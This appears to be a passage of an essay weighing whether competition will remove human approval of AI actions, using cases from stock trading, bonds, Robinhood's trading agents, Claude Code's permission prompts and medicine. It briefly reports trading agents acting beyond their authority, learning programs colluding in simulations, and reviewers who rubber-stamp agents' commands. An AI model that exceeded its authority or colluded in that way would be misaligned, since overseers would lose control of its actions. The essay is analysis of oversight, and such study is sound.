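The regulators' staff also thought the slowdown was probably why the NYSE had no cancelled trades. They left open whether it made matters worse elsewhere. Orders that could not trade immediately on the NYSE may have gone to other markets and pushed prices down further there, or the pause may have attracted new buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The NYSE's good result therefore does not prove that its design made the whole market safer.

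Beunza and Millo also doubt that the arrangement can last indefinitely. A few auctions a day may not be enough to train the next generation of floor traders, and firms that earn more from their algorithms may stop investing in people.

### When the floor closed

A better test of what floor traders contribute came on 23 March 2020, when the NYSE closed its floor because of COVID-19 and trading continued electronically. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE stocks with similar NASDAQ stocks, which did not trade on a floor, much as Hendershott and Moulton had done for the Hybrid Market. Spreads in the NYSE stocks widened relative to the others, and prices became less accurate. Pricing errors rose by 2 to 6%, according to *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a summary from Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo.

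The closure came during a market panic, and the comparison cannot separate its effects from any effects of the panic that fell more heavily on NYSE companies. Brogaard and colleagues also studied two partial reopenings of the floor under different conditions, which makes coincidence less likely. They concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Another reason, according to Roesch, is that clients can give a floor broker some discretion in carrying out orders.

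The effect is modest, but it suggests that people can still contribute once the machines are good enough. These traders did so 13 years after automatic execution became the norm, without approving every order.

It is less certain that competition will keep people on the trading floor. Everyone who trades a stock benefits from a narrower spread and a more accurate price, but the exchange and the floor firms pay to keep people there. When the NYSE redesigned the market makers' job in 2008, it had to introduce subsidies to help them stay in business.

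## Whether other uses of AI resemble stock trading

The fourth premise of Gwern's economic argument is that other uses of AI resemble trading in the ways that matter. Five features of fast stock trading made it costly to have a person approve each order, or made that step easy to drop. The table shows how the argument changes in a business that lacks one of them.

| Feature of fast stock trading | What happens where it is missing |
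|---|---|
| A small lead in speed takes the whole gain | Waiting for a person costs something, but a slower firm can survive |
| Actions are digital and standardised | Somebody still has to negotiate, sign or handle things, so dropping the approval saves less |
| Firms can quickly measure results in money | Firms cannot easily tell whether the person was helping, so habit and caution count for more |
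| The firm bears much of its own loss | The firm has less reason to pay for a check, so people may leave the loop sooner |
| The law allows unattended action | Competition cannot remove the person until the law changes |

A business that differs from stock trading can still face more pressure than trading firms do to drop human approval, for example when its mistakes mostly harm strangers.

Delay is also only one reason to drop human approval. In the earlier formula, the reviewer's wages (*w*) and mistakes (*e*) count just as much as the delay (*d*), so a field with no race for speed may still drop approval because reviewers cost too much or catch too little.

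### Bonds and large trades

Corporate bonds are less standardised than shares. A company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own interest rate and repayment date. Investors used to trade bonds by phoning dealers and haggling. Much electronic bond trading is a faster version of this, with an investor sending several dealers a request for quotes and picking the best price. A lead of a few microseconds rarely matters in this kind of trading.

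The research firm Coalition Greenwich tracks how much of the US bond market trades electronically:

| US bonds | Electronic share of volume |
|---|---|
| Treasury (federal government) | 61% (October 2026) |
| Investment-grade corporate | 53% (June 2026) |
| High-yield (riskier) corporate | 34% (June 2026) |
| Municipal | 18.7% (2025) |

The Treasury figure is from Jakubowski (2026), *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge*; the corporate figures are from The DESK's *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June* (2026); and the municipal figure is from Bond Case Briefs' *US Muni Market Expands, Automation Trails* (2026). The share falls as the bonds become less alike. All Treasury bonds come from one government, which issues them in very large batches, while thousands of states, cities and other public bodies issue municipal bonds.

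These figures overstate how much trading happens without people, because a person may still send the request and accept the quote. Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) reports a closer measure, which is that algorithms account for about 54% of the investment-grade bond volume traded through requests for quotes on Tradeweb, a large trading platform.

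People still handle most of the largest trades. By the end of 2025, about 35% of investment-grade trades worth $5 million or more were electronic, up from 7% just under a decade earlier. An investor with a large holding to sell has a reason to trade by phone, because if they ask many dealers for a price, all of them learn that a big sale is coming. Analysts at Barclays, which compiled these figures, think the electronic share could rise to 60%.

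Cost drives this change more than speed does, since a dealer who takes a minute longer to answer doesn't lose everything. On trades above $5 million, the spread fell from about 7.6 to 4.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in two years. The change also saves a lot of labour. One fund's trader sold and bought $600 million of bonds in under an hour, which would have taken days of phone calls a few years earlier.

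Bond traders have kept their jobs so far. According to The DESK's *US credit traders watch volumes, e-trading grow*, the average high-yield desk grew from 2 to 2.2 traders in a year, while trading volume grew much faster. Coalition Greenwich attributes the difference to automation.

### Language-model trading agents

An ordinary trading algorithm follows rules that its programmers wrote, whereas an agent built on a language model can read the news, form a plan and place the orders. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, meaning that such agents will assist people or trade within tight limits. Gong expects the least autonomy in portfolio management, where managers have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their clients' interest. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how much autonomy firms grant these agents.

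Professional traders also expect to remain in trading. In St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, they cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the economist Itay Goldstein, who has no such stake, calls algorithms "necessary for competing" in high-frequency trading but expects people to remain in markets because they may have information that algorithms lack.

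Individual investors are moving faster. In September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. The agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and can trade overnight. Each has its own account, and customers can limit how much it trades at a time. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that customers approve each order by default but can turn approvals off, and that they bear the losses either way. (Roberts describes approval as something customers opt into.)

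Customers may turn off approval requests because they are asked too often, rather than because of a race for speed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money for 21 days in a market of 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes and internet fads. The system called the language model 7.5 million times, or about once every 14 minutes for each agent. A person could easily check an order in that time, but few people would want to be asked a hundred times a day, including at night.

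The difference between professionals and individuals is better explained by the law and by who pays for mistakes. People who invest their own money owe no one a fiduciary duty. Robinhood decides how easy it is to turn approvals off, but its customers pay for bad trades. Roberts writes that legal liability for agents' mistakes is still unclear. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned that trading agents can act beyond their authority, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

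Agents may also harm other traders in ways that profit their owners, who then have no reason to pay someone to prevent the harm. In simulations by Goldstein and two colleagues, trading programs that learned by trial and error ended up colluding without communicating. Each traded less aggressively than it could have, which kept profits high for all of them and made prices less informative.

People may be more useful reviewing an agent's strategy than approving its orders. *AllPath* (2026) describes an agent that trades in a practice account and proposes changes to its own instructions. In one period a person had to approve each change, and in another the changes took effect after passing automated checks. The person vetoed two changes that had passed those checks. The evidence comes from one agent trading without real money, and a veto doesn't prove that the change was bad. But a strategy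 can usually wait a day for review, so human review can be worth keeping even if it catches few problems.

### Coding agents

Programming has several of the features that made trading easy to automate. The actions are digital, tests give quick feedback, and the law generally lets a program run commands unattended. Programmers don't compete over microseconds as traders do, but they have still been letting AI run commands without their approval.

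Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Experienced users are more permissive. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. That share passed 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

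In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual users and teams. The check lets safe commands through and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Before the change, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task in which one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of a routine one. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

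This is a fall in *p*, the formula's term for the reviewer's chance of catching a bad action. It fell because people stopped reading carefully, which can happen even if the software gets no safer. Anthropic therefore cites quality, as well as fewer interruptions, as a reason for removing human approval. Among business customers, users of the automated check also submitted about 25% more code changes, although they may already have been more productive.

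Anthropic sells this product, and its testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have hurt them. A careful engineer would probably catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Reviewing one plan takes far less time than reviewing a hundred commands, so competition creates less pressure to skip the review.

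### AI research

AI companies compete to release better models, so they have more to gain from speed than most software firms, but OpenAI says people are still central to AI development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up AI research and where they remain unreliable. The company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

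These figures measure who can do the work, not who approves it. Gwern's first premise assumes the machine is already good enough, which isn't yet true for much AI research. This limitation keeps humans involved only while the agents fail. Once agents finish a day's work in minutes, human review will take up most of the time, as in the Amdahl's law examples.

### Medicine

Prescribing is much less like trading. A patient with acne can wait a day, the results take weeks to appear, and a mistake harms the patient. The law also normally requires a licensed professional to write the prescription.

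Dropping the doctor's approval would mainly save the cost of the doctor's time, and whether that is worth it depends on the possible loss, *L*. A cream for mild acne is unlikely to do serious harm, so a regulator might let doctors check a sample of prescriptions afterwards instead of approving each one, the kind of gradual handover that Karnofsky accepted. The regulator could reasonably refuse the same change for chemotherapy, because a single error can kill.

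A doctor who reviews an AI's prescriptions only after they go out can correct a bad one but cannot stop it from being issued. Where the law requires a doctor's approval, a company cannot drop that step to get ahead of its rivals, however good its software is.

### Gwern's chess, aviation and drone examples

Gwern's examples from outside trading also rest on more than speed. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, players at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they chose between moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, wins came increasingly from human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. This is an example of the reviewer's own errors, *e*, outweighing the benefit of having a reviewer. But chess is an easy case, since every game has a clear result and a mistake harms nobody outside the game.

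Aviation supports Gwern's argument less well. Gwern points out that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts that pilots make flying safer on balance. But the human share of accidents would rise as equipment became more reliable, even if pilots flew as well as ever. That share also leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. Airlines still employ pilots decades after the autopilot arrived. Regulators require them, and a crash is so expensive that pilots can be worth their wages even if they rarely prevent one.

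The drone example is mostly about staffing. The US Air Force had trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that the workload was turning them into rubber stamps. One way war does resemble fast trading is that the side that shoots first may win the whole engagement. Opposing armies also have no common regulator that could make both keep a person in the loop. Gwern adds that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing weapons that people would audit only after the fact, though discussing such weapons is very different from using them.

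### Barak's and Drexler's objections

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that companies will build agents and does not insist on a human in the loop, but he disputes that being an agent is what makes a system intelligent. A language model gets most of its ability from predicting text, which takes trillions of small learning steps. A system could not take that many if it had to act in the world and wait for a reward each time. Barak estimated that prediction used 99.9% of the computing power that went into models such as GPT-3.5, though the share has probably fallen as companies train models more heavily by trial and error. If he is right, a stock-trading agent would be a very large predictor with a small amount of extra training that lets it act.

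Gwern concedes part of this, calling reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Gwern also remarks that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents well.

Barak's objection weakens Gwern's claim about intelligence but not the fourth premise. His picture even supports the economic argument, because if nearly all the expense goes into the predictor, its owner can cheaply turn it into an agent.

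Eric Drexler objects that specialised AI services will win in the market. Stock trading supports him, since a high-frequency program does one narrow job and, according to Hall, firms prefer simple and predictable algorithms. But these programs also act without human approval, so Gwern can be right about autonomy even if Drexler is right about specialisation. Claude Code and Robinhood's agents are evidence against Drexler, because they run on general-purpose models.

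Gwern would probably reply that something has to pass work from one service to the next. If a person does it, they become the slowest part of the process, so customers will pay for a program that also handles this step.

### Rules and company restraint

A rule can survive competition if it covers every firm that wants the same customers. The old trade-through rule helped keep the NYSE's specialists in business for years, and US brokers cannot legally skip pre-trade limits to gain an edge. Location also affects how easily a rule can be avoided. A state can enforce its own conditions on prescribing because a patient needs a prescription that a local pharmacy will accept, but a programmer can avoid a local rule about coding agents much more easily by using one from another country.

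Voluntary restraint is harder to sustain because only the company that holds back is put at a disadvantage. An AI company could probably survive a delay of several weeks, whereas a firm in the London trading races could lose by being a millisecond late. But delaying an agent's release does not ensure that a person will approve its actions, so a company willing to wait might still drop human approval if its rivals did.

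*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules would spread the burden of waiting across all the competitors they cover.
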